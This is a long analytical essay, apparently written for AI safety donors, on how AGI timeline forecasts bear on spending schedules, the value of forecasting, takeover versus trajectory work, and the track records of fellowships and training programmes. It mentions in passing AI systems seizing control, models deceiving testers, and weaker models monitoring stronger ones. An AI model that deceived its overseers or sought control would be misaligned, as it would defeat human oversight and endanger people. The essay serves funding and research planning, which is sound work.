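| 15 years | 64% | 2% | Almost none |

With a median AGI arrival date of 2040 or 2050, the best plan in the second model uses up to about 3 per cent of capacity a year on direct work in the early years, or 5 to 10 per cent with a median of 2030. Most direct work comes around the time AGI is likely to arrive. This supports Ord's 2014 advice to build up people and resources first and leave most specialist work until later, at least when AGI is far off.

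Unspent capacity includes money in the bank as well as training, and the second model doesn't separate the two, so these percentages don't mean that a donor should put 90 per cent of a budget into training. The model also assumes that capacity grows by 40 per cent a year at first, without accounting for the cost of that growth. A more serious problem in late 2026 is that the arrival curve gives almost no probability to the first few years. Cook and Corlouer acknowledged that giving those years some weight would raise early spending on direct work. Ord reported that Kokotajlo's forecast puts a 10 per cent chance on the first year alone.

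A donor should also estimate how long each grant's effects will last individually, rather than rely on the labels "research" and "influence". A campaign for legislation counts as influence, which loses half its value in under three years, and a test of a current model counts as research, which keeps 97 per cent of its value after a year. By the earlier ratings, however, a law lasts much longer than that and a test loses its value much faster.

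Even for research, a fading rate of 3 per cent a year may be too low. Cook guessed that between 1 and 30 per cent of research on the language models of 2022 would still be useful if AGI came in 2050. Over those 28 years, that guess implies fading of 4 to 16 per cent a year. At the model's rate of 3 per cent, 43 per cent would still be useful. The essay's calculation used 38 years instead of 28, which made the fading look slower. Faster fading would make long-term savings, and investment in people who can change topics, look better than the published results suggest.

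### What a better forecast is worth

If the best spending schedule depends on timelines, a fund might gain by paying for better forecasts. *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) estimates the size of this gain using two forecasts, a short one with a median of 2027 and a medium one with a median of 2039. It calculates how well the best schedule for each forecast does if the other forecast is correct.

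According to Cook's summary, a funder who goes from near certainty in medium timelines to near certainty in short ones, and changes the spending schedule to match, raises the chance of success by 40 per cent. The reverse change raises it by 20 per cent. In the worked example for a problem of medium difficulty, however, the reverse change gives the larger gain.

| Schedule the fund follows | Chance of success if the short forecast is right | Chance of success if the medium forecast is right |
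|---|---|---|
| Best for the short forecast | 21.3% | 12.7% |
| Best for the medium forecast | 17.8% | 17.2% |

A fund that wrongly plans for medium timelines can improve its chance from 17.8 to 21.3 per cent, a gain of 20 per cent. One that wrongly plans for short timelines can improve its chance from 12.7 to 17.2 per cent, a gain of 35 per cent. Cook also writes that people who are mistakenly confident in short timelines gain the most. This agrees with the table, so the summary probably swaps the two percentage gains.

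For Cook's fund, wrongly expecting AGI soon causes a larger loss than wrongly expecting it late. Delaney's asymmetry argument has the opposite conclusion, but Delaney was considering strategy in general, while Cook's fund can't recover money it has spent. The gap is wider still in Cook's version of the capacity model. Correcting a mistaken belief in short timelines is worth about 45 per cent, against 18 per cent for the opposite mistake, because the fund has used up its capacity on direct work that fades before AGI arrives.

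The table puts an upper limit on the value of better forecasting for a fund that assigns each forecast a 50 per cent chance. Following the medium schedule gives the fund an average chance of success of 17.5 per cent. Knowing for certain which forecast was right would raise that average to about 19.3 per cent, a relative gain of 10 per cent. The true gain would be smaller, because a schedule designed for a 50 per cent chance of each forecast would do better than either schedule in the table.

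By the sensitivity figures in the original 2022 essay, having about 20 per cent more money would help the fund about as much as knowing the arrival date for certain. For a donor with $10 million, certainty would therefore be worth at most about $2 million, and nobody can supply it. Changes in credence of less than 10 percentage points bring little or no gain, and even a move from 40 to 60 per cent hardly matters. Most of the forecast revisions of 2026 would probably not justify a new budget for a donor who was already unsure. A donor who is 95 per cent confident of arrival by 2028, and is spending accordingly, has much more reason to pay for a second opinion.

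Cook was less confident in the results than in the original spending schedules. These results also leave out some uses of a forecast, such as choosing which companies to influence or persuading a government to act.

### Models with slower spending

Dickens (2021), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?*, built a simpler model with much lower spending rates. In the model, all donors act together and decide once a decade how much to spend. Making AGI safe takes an unknown amount of research. If donors have funded enough of it by the time AGI arrives, they can spend any remaining money on other good things, but if they haven't, everyone dies.

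| Median arrival | Best spending in Dickens's 2021 model |
|---|---|
| In 10 years | 5% a year for the first decade, then 1–2% |
| About 2050 | Little at first, rising to about 3% a year around the median date |
| In 100 years | Nothing for 50 years, then about 1% a year |

When the median forecast for AGI is eight to ten years away, Dickens's model gives a spending rate of 5 per cent a year, and Cook and Corlouer's gives 25 to 35 per cent. The main reason is probably that they value money left over after AGI differently. Cook and Corlouer gave it no value, while Dickens made welfare after AGI depend on the logarithm of remaining capital. An earlier draft of Dickens's model left this out, and its best schedules called for spending much more each decade, sometimes the whole fund at once. One reader objected that if a friendly AGI can prevent all later disasters, the future will be enormously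 valuable whether or not donors have money left, so they should simply maximise the chance of reaching it. Dickens had no firm view on this and kept the new version because it is a harder test of whether short timelines justify faster spending.

The dispute over saving for the intelligence explosion depends on when money will be most useful. MacAskill's draft figure of spending 5 per cent before the end of 2029 makes sense if that time is around or after the arrival of AGI, but it is far too low for a fund whose only goal is preparedness when AGI arrives. Spending 12 per cent of the remaining capital each year, as in Cook and Corlouer's case of medium difficulty and a 2040 median, would use up about a third of a fund in three years if it earned no returns. This is close to Manifund's suggestion of 30 to 50 per cent.

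Dickens's model also allows the fund to turn money into research instantly and on any scale, so waiting loses nothing as long as AGI hasn't arrived. In Cook and Corlouer's model, the exponents make a rush of spending at the end less effective. Their assumption looks more realistic for research that people have to do.

In the comments, Dickens adapted the model to the choice between direct research and recruiting more researchers, though he wasn't sure the adaptation was correct. If the community has 1 per cent of the labour it needs, recruitment yields 20 per cent a year and the median AGI date is 2050, the best plan in the adapted model is to spend all labour on recruitment until 2050, then put about 30 per cent of each decade's labour into direct research. Assuming a high growth rate can therefore postpone all direct work until a date by which AGI is as likely as not to have arrived.

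Dickens returned to the subject with a personal fund to give away. Dickens (2026), in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, starts from the rule that someone who knew the arrival date would give an equal amount every year until then. Someone who doesn't know it can divide the fund among the possible dates:

share of the fund to give in year *T* = sum, over every arrival year *t* from *T* onwards, of P(arrival in year *t*) / *t*

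If AGI is equally likely to arrive in five years or ten, the donor spends half the fund evenly over five years and the other half evenly over ten. A donor with $10 million therefore gives $1.5 million a year for the first five years and $0.5 million a year for the next five. If the forecast has a median of seven years and a wide spread, the donor spends about 20 per cent of the starting sum in the first year and less each year afterwards. Applied roughly to the forecasts in the earlier discount table, the method gives first-year spending of about 13 per cent under Ord's forecast and 27 per cent under Kokotajlo's.

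The formula assumes that giving evenly is right. Dickens justifies this by saying that the compounding benefits of early gifts roughly balance the better information behind later ones. The formula also leaves out investment returns, which one commenter thought could reach 50 to 100 per cent a year in funds that bet on AI. Dickens usually assumes 5 per cent and replied that a few years of very high returns are no reason to expect more, since shares that do very well for three to five years have tended to lag the market afterwards.

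### Weaknesses of the 2022 model

The precise percentages from 2022 don't deserve much trust. The model has around 40 inputs, and Cook spent at least five minutes thinking about each, "sometimes no more". The software can also return a schedule that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. One reader of the essay thought its mistakes made the numerical conclusions unreliable, but agreed that the general approach was sound for someone who controls the whole budget.

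Cook and Corlouer considered the treatment of outside research their model's biggest weakness, especially for long timelines. The totals leave out research that universities or AI companies do on their own. If outsiders will do most of the work by 2045, a fund's savings for that year matter much less than the model implies, which is another form of the argument from neglectedness.

The model also measures success on a single day. Gan's model instead has a danger period of 18 months, so research finished before the period begins is worth more than research finished halfway through.

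The published schedules assume a single fund, which is perhaps the most important simplification for a small donor. Someone who controls $10 million of a much larger total has to consider how everyone else is spending. If the rest of the community spends only a third of the best amount on research, the next dollar buys about 2.2 times as much research as it would under the best schedule. A small donor should then spend faster than the published rates, possibly giving the whole $10 million at once. If others respond by cutting their own spending, much of that advantage disappears.

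### What has changed since 2022

The model's starting capital was out of date within weeks. Of the $32.3 billion that Cook and Corlouer attributed to the effective altruism community, $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Potential funding has since grown far beyond the model's range. *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026) puts the value of the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI alone at about $220 billion in May 2026, though most of it may go to other causes. In the model, multiplying the starting capital by ten roughly doubles the chance of success, from 32 to 67 per cent, and calls for a much higher rate of spending.

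Timelines have moved almost as much. Cook and Corlouer cited a Metaculus median of 2040, and the latest estimate is April 2030. Ord's median of 2038 is about 12 years away, which falls between the model's 2030 and 2040 cases, which were 8 and 18 years away in 2022. For a problem of medium difficulty, the model's spending rates for those cases were 30 and 12 per cent a year.

The growth rate may need revising too. If the tenfold return that MacAskill and Davidson consider plausible took five years, money would grow by 58 per cent a year, well above Cook's range. In this model, faster growth favours spending a larger share now, at least within the range that Cook and Corlouer tested. This is probably because a fund that will be richer later has less need to save today, since each year's spending has its own diminishing returns.

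Influence has probably become more expensive, as assumed in the model. AIGSI × AISGF's *Preventing AI from killing everyone*, a fundraising page for two campaign groups, puts the AI industry's spending on super PACs (American political spending groups) at hundreds of millions of dollars. The two campaign groups have a reason to make their opponents look strong, but spending on that scale would make it harder for a $10 million donor to win a political contest.

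The best time to spend depends most on the expected arrival of new donors. In a scenario from Chuzeville's *AI safety philanthropic capital* (2026), the money available for AI safety jumps from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, more in one year than the entire starting fund in the 2022 model. The field could responsibly use only $0.92 billion of it at first and could not absorb the full amount until 2033. With Cook and Corlouer's exponent for research, a dollar spent in 2027 would buy about 1.8 times as much as a dollar spent in 2028, even if donors held back everything the field couldn't use. Savings would have to grow by nearly 80 per cent in that year to make up the difference.

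Chuzeville's figures are a scenario, not a forecast, and they depend on share prices that could collapse. But Cook and Corlouer noticed the same shortage in 2022, when funders didn't have enough people to assess grants or enough projects that could grow. A donor can ease it by paying now to train grantmakers and, as Manifund suggests, to start organisations.

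## Expert estimates of leverage under early and late arrival

Cook and Corlouer gave success the same value whenever AI arrives, less 2 per cent a year for other disasters. William MacAskill and Mia Taylor think the value may vary much more, because preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the surviving world then goes well. In their January 2026 note for Forethought, they estimated that the world would go best if AI research became fully automated around 2035. By their figures, a donor trying to prevent a takeover should prepare for automation in 2027 instead only if the money would reduce the risk by at least 29 to 54 per cent more in that case than in the 2035 case.

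The note compares three scenarios, in which full automation arrives by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American companies very likely builds transformative AI, and progress then speeds up sharply, mostly through better software. Governments have made little use of AI and signed no binding agreements about it. By 2035, AI at today's level has had about a decade to spread through the economy, and China may be in the lead. By 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead.

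MacAskill and Taylor also expect progress after automation to be slower if automation comes later. AI can speed up its own development by improving software, designing better chips or expanding chip production. Software improves fastest, and AI will probably automate that work first. If each improvement in AI is difficult and expensive, AI will arrive later and advance more slowly afterwards.

### Preventing a takeover and improving what follows

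A donor can do good in two ways, according to the note. *Takeover impact* comes from lowering the risk that AI systems seize control. *Trajectory impact* comes from making the future better if they don't, for example by stopping a small group from using AI to stage a coup. On a scale where the future after a takeover is worth 0 and the best achievable future is worth 1:

gain = increase in the chance of avoiding takeover × default value of a future without takeover + chance of avoiding takeover × increase in the value of that future

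The value of each kind of work therefore depends on how well the other problem is going. Suppose a future without a takeover would be worth 0.27, and the chance of avoiding one is about 80 per cent. A grant that raises this chance by one percentage point gains 0.0027, while a grant that raises the value of the future by 0.01 gains 0.008. The second gain is about three times as large, though it may also be much harder to achieve.

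For trajectory work, MacAskill and Taylor tentatively recommend preparing for dates around 2045, because they think humanity is more likely to avoid a takeover if AI comes late. More people will have worked on the problem, and other sciences will have had up to eighteen more years of progress. Slower advances also make it easier to use weaker, trusted models to monitor stronger ones. The best counterargument is that today's models learn from human writing and so understand human values well. Later AI might not, for instance if it were trained from scratch to win strategy games.

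They are unsure whether a donor could improve the future more at a later date. Researchers would understand the problems better by then, since some threats, such as coups carried out with AI, have received thorough public analysis only in the past few years. But many people in AI safety now work at or with the leading companies, and they would have less influence over a government project or a Chinese one.

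### The calculation for 2027, 2035 and 2045

To compare work on AI takeover under different arrival dates, Taylor and MacAskill each estimated the default value of the future. They assumed that nearly all of this value depends on reaching something close to the best possible future, and that four problems could prevent this. Each row below gives the chance of avoiding one problem, given that there is no AI takeover and the world has avoided the problems in the rows above.

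| Problem to avoid | Taylor, 2027 | Taylor, 2035 | Taylor, 2045 | MacAskill, 2027 | MacAskill, 2035 | MacAskill, 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people control nearly all resources | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Another global catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Too few people with power have good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
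| Poor reflection or failed bargaining between value systems | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Value of the future, as the note gives it | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |
| Product of the four factors | 0.210 | 0.275 | 0.157 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

In the first row, both estimators give 2035 the best chance. A sudden acceleration in 2027 would make a coup in the United States easier, and by 2045 China would be more likely to dominate.

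The second row, which covers war and engineered pandemics, hardly affects the result. The chance of avoiding them falls slightly over time because the world spends more years with dangerous technology before more advanced AI can help protect it.

In the third row, "good enough" values are those that careful reflection would turn into the right ones. Taylor worries that people will lock in hasty choices if AI comes early. MacAskill's figures are far lower, partly because he gives some weight to the view that only people broadly sympathetic to utilitarianism would have good enough values.

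Even people with good values could fail in the ways listed in the fourth row. They might settle their values too soon, adopt a false but persuasive ideology, or be unable to make deals with people who want something else. MacAskill felt especially unsure about this factor. He generally expects the best ideas to win in an open society, but he considers Taylor's suggestion that only a state with tight control over information could resist AI-made propaganda. If that is right, Chinese dominance would improve this one factor.

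The note gives 0.14 for Taylor's 2045 scenario, but the four factors multiply to about 0.157. With the corrected figure, 2035 is worth 75 per cent more than 2045 instead of 93 per cent more, and the order of the three dates doesn't change. MacAskill's small discrepancy for 2045 is probably due to rounding.

The threshold for choosing 2027 is the value for 2035 divided by the value for 2027, which is 0.27 / 0.21 = 1.29 on Taylor's figures and 0.068 / 0.044 = 1.54 on MacAskill's. If a grant could lower the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario, a donor should prefer a grant aimed at 2027 only if it would lower the risk in the 2027 scenario by more than 1.29 points on Taylor's figures, or 1.54 on MacAskill's.

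This threshold doesn't account for how likely each date is. A donor who thinks 2035 is twice as likely as 2027 needs 2.6 to 3.1 times as much risk reduction in 2027 to justify choosing 2027.

### How much depends on China

Taylor's inputs for the first row show how important China is to the result. They include the chance that each country gains a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all the others:

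chance of extreme concentration = P(China dominates) × 0.5 + P(US dominates) × P(a coup there)

For 2027, Taylor gives China a 10 per cent chance of dominating and the United States an 85 per cent chance, with a 22 per cent risk of a coup if the United States dominates. On these estimates, China contributes 5 percentage points to the chance of extreme concentration and the United States contributes 19. For 2045, Taylor gives China a 50 per cent chance of dominating and the United States a 35 per cent chance, with a 7 per cent risk of a coup if the United States dominates. China then contributes 25 points and the United States 2. MacAskill's inputs have a similar pattern, with China contributing about 15 of the 20 points in 2045.

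One reader asked why we should expect the United States to lose its lead, and complained that the note barely explained such an important premise. It does offer some reasons. More time gives Chinese companies more chances to overtake their rivals and learn to make advanced chips. A later acceleration may also depend more on industrial production, which China may be better at expanding. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord adds that American export controls could have backfired by 2035, after giving Chinese chipmakers a strong motive and 13 years to catch up. These are fair reasons to expect China's chances to rise, but they don't establish a rise from 10 to 50 per cent.

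A donor who rejects the premise has even less reason to prepare for 2027. If each country's chance of dominating stayed at its 2027 level, Taylor's value for 2035 would rise from 0.275 to 0.297, and work aimed at 2027 would have to reduce risk by 41 per cent more than work aimed at 2035, instead of about 30 per cent more. The value for 2045 would rise only to 0.186. But China also accounts for some of the decline in the last two factors by 2045. If both factors stayed at their 2035 levels, 2045 would be worth about as much as 2035.

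Different assumptions could reverse the ranking. Lowering Taylor's estimate of the chance of good enough values in 2035 from 65 per cent to 49 would put the 2027 scenario slightly ahead. Lowering MacAskill's from 19.5 per cent to 12 would do the same. Taylor calls the inputs for the second, third and fourth problems "illegible guesses".

The result surprised MacAskill and Taylor, who had both expected the future to go better if AI came late because the early scenarios seemed so chaotic. After finishing the exercise, they thought that a slightly different model, or the same estimates made on another day, could easily have put 2027 first. They consider the calculation less important than the general point that a donor should ask what a takeover would destroy as well as how to prevent one.

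### Why donors and researchers may choose different dates

Forethought recommends that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start work at once focus on early dates for the full automation of AI research, and that donors focus on dates closer to 2035. If full automation happens by the end of 2027, skilled people will be scarcer than money. If it happens around 2035, organisations could grow more gradually, and donors would be more likely to have time to use AI labour.

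This reasoning is strongest for very large donors. A donor with $10 million may find a team that is ready to work but short of money, and a grant to that team would pay for the kind of labour that Forethought wants to direct towards early arrival. But if the best researchers already have salaries and enough computing power, another grant to their employer may add very little.

For a small donor, early work may easily be neglected enough to meet MacAskill and Taylor's condition. Under Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic returns, a dollar's effect is inversely proportional to everyone's total spending so far. Early work therefore meets the condition if total spending by 2035 is at least 1.29 to 1.54 times the total by 2027, which seems very likely after eight more years of grants. If the donor could instead save the money at 5 per cent a year until 2035, the total would have to be 1.9 to 2.3 times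 as large, which is still plausible. This assumes that money is equally easy to use at both dates, and that the donor doesn't spend the extra eight years recruiting people.

The case for giving aimed at the 2027 scenario has also weakened since the note appeared, when almost two years of that scenario remained. As of December 2026, about thirteen months remain, so an organisation that takes a year to hire its staff would start work just as the scenario ended. A donor can still help an existing team test models or fund political work already under way.

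Delaney similarly argues that staff at leading AI companies and in key government posts should focus more on very early arrival dates, and high-school students on later ones, even if they all agree on the forecast. Work on an AI company's internal policies can matter very soon, American government policy matters at almost any date, and policy work in China or in middle powers matters more if AI comes later. A donor can use these distinctions by asking who will do the work and when that person will have the most influence.

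### The case for early arrival

In the main reply to Ord's essay, Greenblatt argued that most people should focus on early arrival. In March 2026 he gave about a 25 per cent chance of full automation of AI research within two and a half years, and 50 per cent within five. His advice was about most of the available labour, weighted by quality, so it is compatible with Forethought's different advice for donors.

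Greenblatt thinks work for early arrival has more leverage partly because it is more neglected now. It is also easier to plan, since less will have changed by then. People can see which companies are likely to build the AI, how they will build it and who will be in government. He adds that people tend to think better about problems that are close and concrete. He also expects early arrival to be riskier, and thinks most work does more good in riskier scenarios.

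According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord agrees that work for early arrival is more concrete and more neglected, and that it addresses the period when society is least prepared. But he objects to telling everyone to choose projects that produce results within a year or two, because some slow projects remain the best option even after their value is discounted for arriving late.

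Greenblatt claims that work aimed at early AI remains useful if AI comes late, which favours spending sooner. But one reader doubted that such work does little harm if AI comes late, since Anthropic and others have used the prospect of early AI to justify building more advanced models themselves. This objection applies far more to helping start a company that competes to build AI than to paying for a safety test, which is much less likely to speed up AI.

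Multiplier's *Timelines to what?*, published by the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, tries to estimate the advantages of early work. It starts with when the most important decisions about AI will be made, which can be before or after the technology arrives. Greenblatt endorsed a rough split that places 15 per cent of the importance of these decisions before 2029 and 40 per cent after 2036. These dates are noticeably later than his forecast for automated AI research, because people who survive the arrival of powerful AI will still have to decide how to use it.

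The article then gives work on scenarios before 2029 three times the leverage of work on scenarios from 2029 to 2036, and gives work on later scenarios one third of the middle period's leverage. The second and third columns of the table below come from the article. The last two apply the same multipliers to Kokotajlo's and Ord's arrival forecasts, with Ord's figures estimated from the points he published.

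| Period | Greenblatt's decision importance | Adjusted for leverage | Kokotajlo's forecast, adjusted | Ord's forecast, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 44% | 60% | 36% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 24% | 25% | 22% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 19% | 9% | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 13% | 6% | 23% |

With these multipliers, the period before 2029 gets more weight than any other, even under Ord's forecast. However, 56 per cent of the weight in Greenblatt's case falls after 2028, so a grant that helps throughout the later periods could be better than one that helps only before 2029. The weights also don't show how a small donor should divide a budget, since it may be best to spend all of it on a single grant.

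Multiplier considers someone deciding whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy. The degree would make the person 40 per cent more effective from 2029 until the end of 2036, but they would lose two years of work. Based on decision importance alone, the person would have 1.4 × 45 = 63 units of impact with the degree and 60 without it. With the leverage adjustment, they would have about 60 units with the degree and 87 without it. The degree would then have to double the person's effectiveness to be worth the delay, whereas a gain of one third was enough before the adjustment.

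A donor funding a fellowship or a degree can do the same calculation, but also needs to know what the student would otherwise do. If the student would have spent those two years in an unrelated job, paying for training loses no early work. The article also counts a master's among the more flexible investments for a later arrival. Research designed for a distant date fares worse because it also suffers from nearsightedness.

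The threefold multiplier is the weakest part of this calculation. It comes from the median answers to a slightly different question in an internal Coefficient Giving survey in 2024, and the article acknowledges that the figure may be completely wrong. If the multiplier measures only how much a grant reduces risk, it is well above Forethought's threshold, and early work is about twice as valuable as work aimed at arrival around 2035. If the survey respondents had already accounted for the value of the future, a donor who adjusted for it again would count it twice.

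Greenblatt's views are also compatible with long-lag grants. In another comment, he wrote that people were doing too little to build the longtermist community, which focuses on humanity's long-term future, and were investing too little in retreats for people interested in AI safety. He values flexible people who try hard to do good. Such people could be useful sooner than one might expect from community-building, especially if they already have relevant skills.

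### When early arrival looks hopeless

If early arrival is riskier, a donor may be able to reduce more risk by preparing for it, unless the early scenario is nearly hopeless, as in Cook and Corlouer's example. Delaney lists an argument for each case. Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely overall may expect most of the risk to come from AI arriving unusually early, perhaps around the 20th percentile of the forecast (about 2031 for Ord). Someone who thinks catastrophe is very likely may do better to prepare for late arrival, where success still seems possible.

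On the S-shaped success curve in Cook and Corlouer's model, a small improvement in preparedness raises the chance of success by an amount proportional to the chance of failure times the chance of success. The next table uses invented figures for donors who all agree that early arrival is 25 percentage points riskier.

| Donor | Risk if AI comes early | Risk if AI comes late | Effect of a small improvement, early compared with late |
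|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 30% | 5% | 4.4 times |
| Moderate | 60% | 35% | 1.1 times |
| Pessimist | 95% | 70% | 0.23 times |

Given the same difference in risk between early and late arrival, the optimist should favour work aimed at early arrival and the pessimist work aimed at late arrival. Greenblatt acknowledges that his argument about riskier scenarios depends on how high he thinks the risk is. A donor who thinks failure is almost certain in 2028 would need to check that a grant could still change the outcome before adopting his conclusion.

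In a comment on *Broad Timelines*, one reader argued that the sooner AI arrives, the less likely researchers are to solve alignment in time, so donors should support more work to delay it. The reader saw pausing AI as the best response to early arrival. A donor who agreed would give up on some technical research for 2028 but would still fund efforts to delay AI.

The prospects for political work may also depend on when AI arrives. Delaney suggests that if the Trump administration is unusually unlikely to accept AI safety regulation, campaigners may have a better chance under a later government. But Ord warns in his essay that years without a disaster could discredit people who are raising the alarm now, leaving them with less influence when AI does arrive.

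Greenblatt points out that several groups persuaded American legislators to drop a moratorium on state AI laws, despite substantial spending by Google, Meta, Amazon and others. Existing organisations with their own supporters, such as children's safety groups, could help with such efforts. This victory is evidence against dismissing all political work before 2029, though it doesn't show that Congress will pass strict safety rules.

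### Disagreements about facts and about values

Some of these disputes are factual, and better evidence could change a donor's mind about whether China will take the lead, whether organisations can use more money quickly, or whether early work will remain useful later. But how much worse a mediocre but survivable future is than an excellent one is a value judgement that such evidence cannot settle. Forethought's threshold depends on both kinds of judgement, as the next table shows.

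| What the donor cares about, besides avoiding an AI takeover | Extra risk reduction needed to choose 2027, Taylor | Extra risk reduction needed to choose 2027, MacAskill |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | None | None |
| Avoiding other catastrophes and rule by a tiny group | 4% | 6% |
| Reaching a near-best future | 29% | 54% |

The middle row uses only the first two factors in the calculation. Most of the threshold comes from the other two, which concern the quality of people's values and how well people reflect on those values. A donor who mainly wants to keep people alive and free from dictatorship has little reason to prefer 2035 on these grounds, and should choose between dates based on how likely each one is and how much a grant would reduce the risk of takeover.

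The same difference in values separates Greenblatt from people who favour late arrival. The counterargument he takes most seriously is that much of the community's work should aim to improve the future beyond preventing a takeover, and that such work has more leverage if AI comes late. He currently rejects both parts, though he is very unsure. A donor could agree with him on all the facts about takeover risk and still prefer to fund trajectory work that assumes AI arrives in 2045.

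Taylor puts the chance of good enough values in 2035 at 65 per cent and MacAskill at 19.5 per cent. This apparent disagreement about values may be partly factual, because they could differ over which values are good enough, over who will hold power, or both. To narrow the gap, someone would first have to ask them both to judge the same description of a future government.

### How far to trust these judgements

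Many of the arguments predate the recent forecasts. In 2020, Kokotajlo asked readers of an online forum how much weight to give early arrival, and they and Kokotajlo discussed neglectedness, the growth of money and knowledge, and the advantage of knowing which companies would build the AI. Some also expected AI safety to become neglected again if progress stalled for decades. Repeating these points in 2026 adds little evidence, though the companies are now easier to identify.

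In 2020, participants thought that the machine-learning methods likely to produce early AI would be harder to make safe than later, more transparent designs. MacAskill and Taylor now suggest instead that today's methods may be unusually safe, because the models learn so much about human values from text. Researchers can test parts of this claim on current models, but they can't yet compare those models with ones that companies might build in 2045.

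The experts' agreement is also weaker evidence than the number of names suggests, because they did not reach their views fully independently. Taylor and MacAskill both put 2035 first even though their values for the future differ by a factor of three to five, but they wrote the note together and exchanged arguments. Delaney and Cotton-Barratt commented on earlier drafts, and the Coefficient Giving article takes both its arguments for early leverage and its dates for important decisions from Greenblatt.

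Nobody has been able to score these experts on leverage the way Todd scored forecasters on AI progress. AI can arrive only once, and even afterwards no one will know how much a different grant would have reduced the risk. The experts' judgement is most useful for finding considerations that a donor has missed and for showing which assumptions change the decision. It supports any particular multiplier, whether 1.29 or 3, much less strongly.

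One of Delaney's readers suggested putting such judgements in a table, with specific projects as rows, arrival dates as columns, and a high, medium or low rating for leverage in each cell. A donor could ask several grantmakers to fill it in separately before they discuss it. If most of them rated a project high for every date, the donor could fund it without first settling the argument over timelines.

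## Records of training and academic programmes

Training programmes' own records show that many graduates start useful work within about a year, though doctorates take much longer. Donors who expect advanced AI soon nevertheless often rule out training as too slow. The records are far less clear about how many graduates would have entered the field anyway.

### Fellowships, courses and doctorates

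MATS, a research fellowship, pairs people who are new to AI safety with experienced researchers. In summer 2026, MATS offered twelve weeks in Berkeley, London or online, with housing, meals, a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing. Kidd, its co-director, puts the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800. A donor with $10 million could therefore pay for about 245 fellows, on top of the 200 or so MATS already supported each year.

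Fellows often publish within months. When MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025, 12 of the 33 respondents from the newest cohort had already published something, as had 22 of the 30 from the cohort before and 17 of the 20 from the oldest cohorts in the data. But publication is a loose measure of usefulness. In an earlier MATS survey, the most common kind of publication was a post on the online forum LessWrong.

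Fellows find jobs almost as quickly. MATS followed up 36 fellows who had stayed on for an extension of the programme in spring 2024. Within five months, 61 per cent were working full-time on AI safety and another 22 per cent were doing some related work. Fellows who stay on are probably more committed than average, so the figures for a whole cohort may be lower.

For a donor, the lag starts on the day of payment. A grant made in December 2026 could pay for fellowship places in summer 2027. Those fellows would finish in August and, at the rate of the 2024 group, most would have full-time jobs in the field by January 2028, about 13 months after the grant. Some papers would appear sooner. Fellowships therefore count as short-lag work, even though their effects may last a whole career, and the earlier estimate of one to three years was too long for many of them.

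Most alumni also stay in the field for at least a year or two. MATS's earlier survey, in 2024, covered people who took part between winter 2021–22 and summer 2023. Of the 72 who replied, 49 per cent worked or interned on AI alignment or control, and 29 per cent did alignment research independently. Independent research can be a precarious living, and one respondent had found short-term grants too stressful to continue. Kidd later reported that 80 per cent of alumni from before 2025 work on AI safety and 10 per cent founded an organisation or team.

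BlueDot Impact teaches introductory courses, mostly online. Longterm Wiki reports, second-hand, that 37 per cent of its 2022 students work full-time in AI safety, but some of them may have done so before they enrolled. The wiki also puts the cost of a career change at $5,000 to $40,000, with MATS near the top of the range. By Kidd's figures, if 80 per cent of MATS fellows end up in the field, the cost is $51,000 for each one who does, even on the generous assumption that none of them would have got there alone.

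Doctorates cost more and take longer than MATS fellowships. If a donor paid $60,000 a year for five years, the $300,000 total would cover about seven MATS fellows. Fully training a researcher takes five to seven years, but doctoral students can do useful research before they graduate, and some leave early for more urgent work. Marius Hobbhahn began safety research in 2022 on a small grant, paused his doctorate, joined MATS in early 2023 and then founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. If advanced AI arrived before a student graduated, the donor would therefore have wasted only part of the grant.

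Academic laboratories grow slowly too. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley opened in 2016, and nine years later one of its members estimated that it had about 18 technical staff. A laboratory can keep a student long enough to train them to supervise others, which is hard to do in twelve weeks.

| Programme | Cost per person | Time to first useful output | Share in the field later | Where the figures come from |
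|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS fellowship | $40,800 | Often under a year | About 80% | Alumni surveys and MATS's own reports |
| BlueDot course | No reliable figure | No reliable figure | 37% of the 2022 students | Second-hand report of a cohort analysis |
| Doctorate | About $300,000 (assumed) | One to three years for early papers (a rough guess) | No reliable figure | Individual cases |

### What people in the field say influenced them

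Coefficient Giving, which funds MATS and BlueDot, has asked people in the field how they entered it. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), by a member of its capacity-building team, describes surveys from 2020 and 2023. Respondents included staff of AI companies and safety organisations, and promising people early in their careers. Coefficient Giving asked them to list the four most important influences on their career, without suggesting any answers.

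Of the 329 people in the 2023 survey, 60 per cent named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding. University groups came first with 25 per cent, followed by the careers charity 80,000 Hours with 20 per cent and effective altruism conferences with 12 per cent. MATS got six mentions, or 2 per cent, and an online AI safety course got five, but both were new at the time. The answers mostly reflect influences from 2020 to 2022, so they are better evidence about student groups than about fellowships.

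The team member acknowledges that the sample was skewed. Some respondents came through the programmes themselves, and knowing who ran the survey may have reminded people of programmes that Coefficient Giving funds. The survey also reached only people who had already entered the field or were likely to, so it left out students who went to a few meetings and then chose other careers. If 82 respondents credit a university group, those groups might have persuaded one member in five or one in five hundred.

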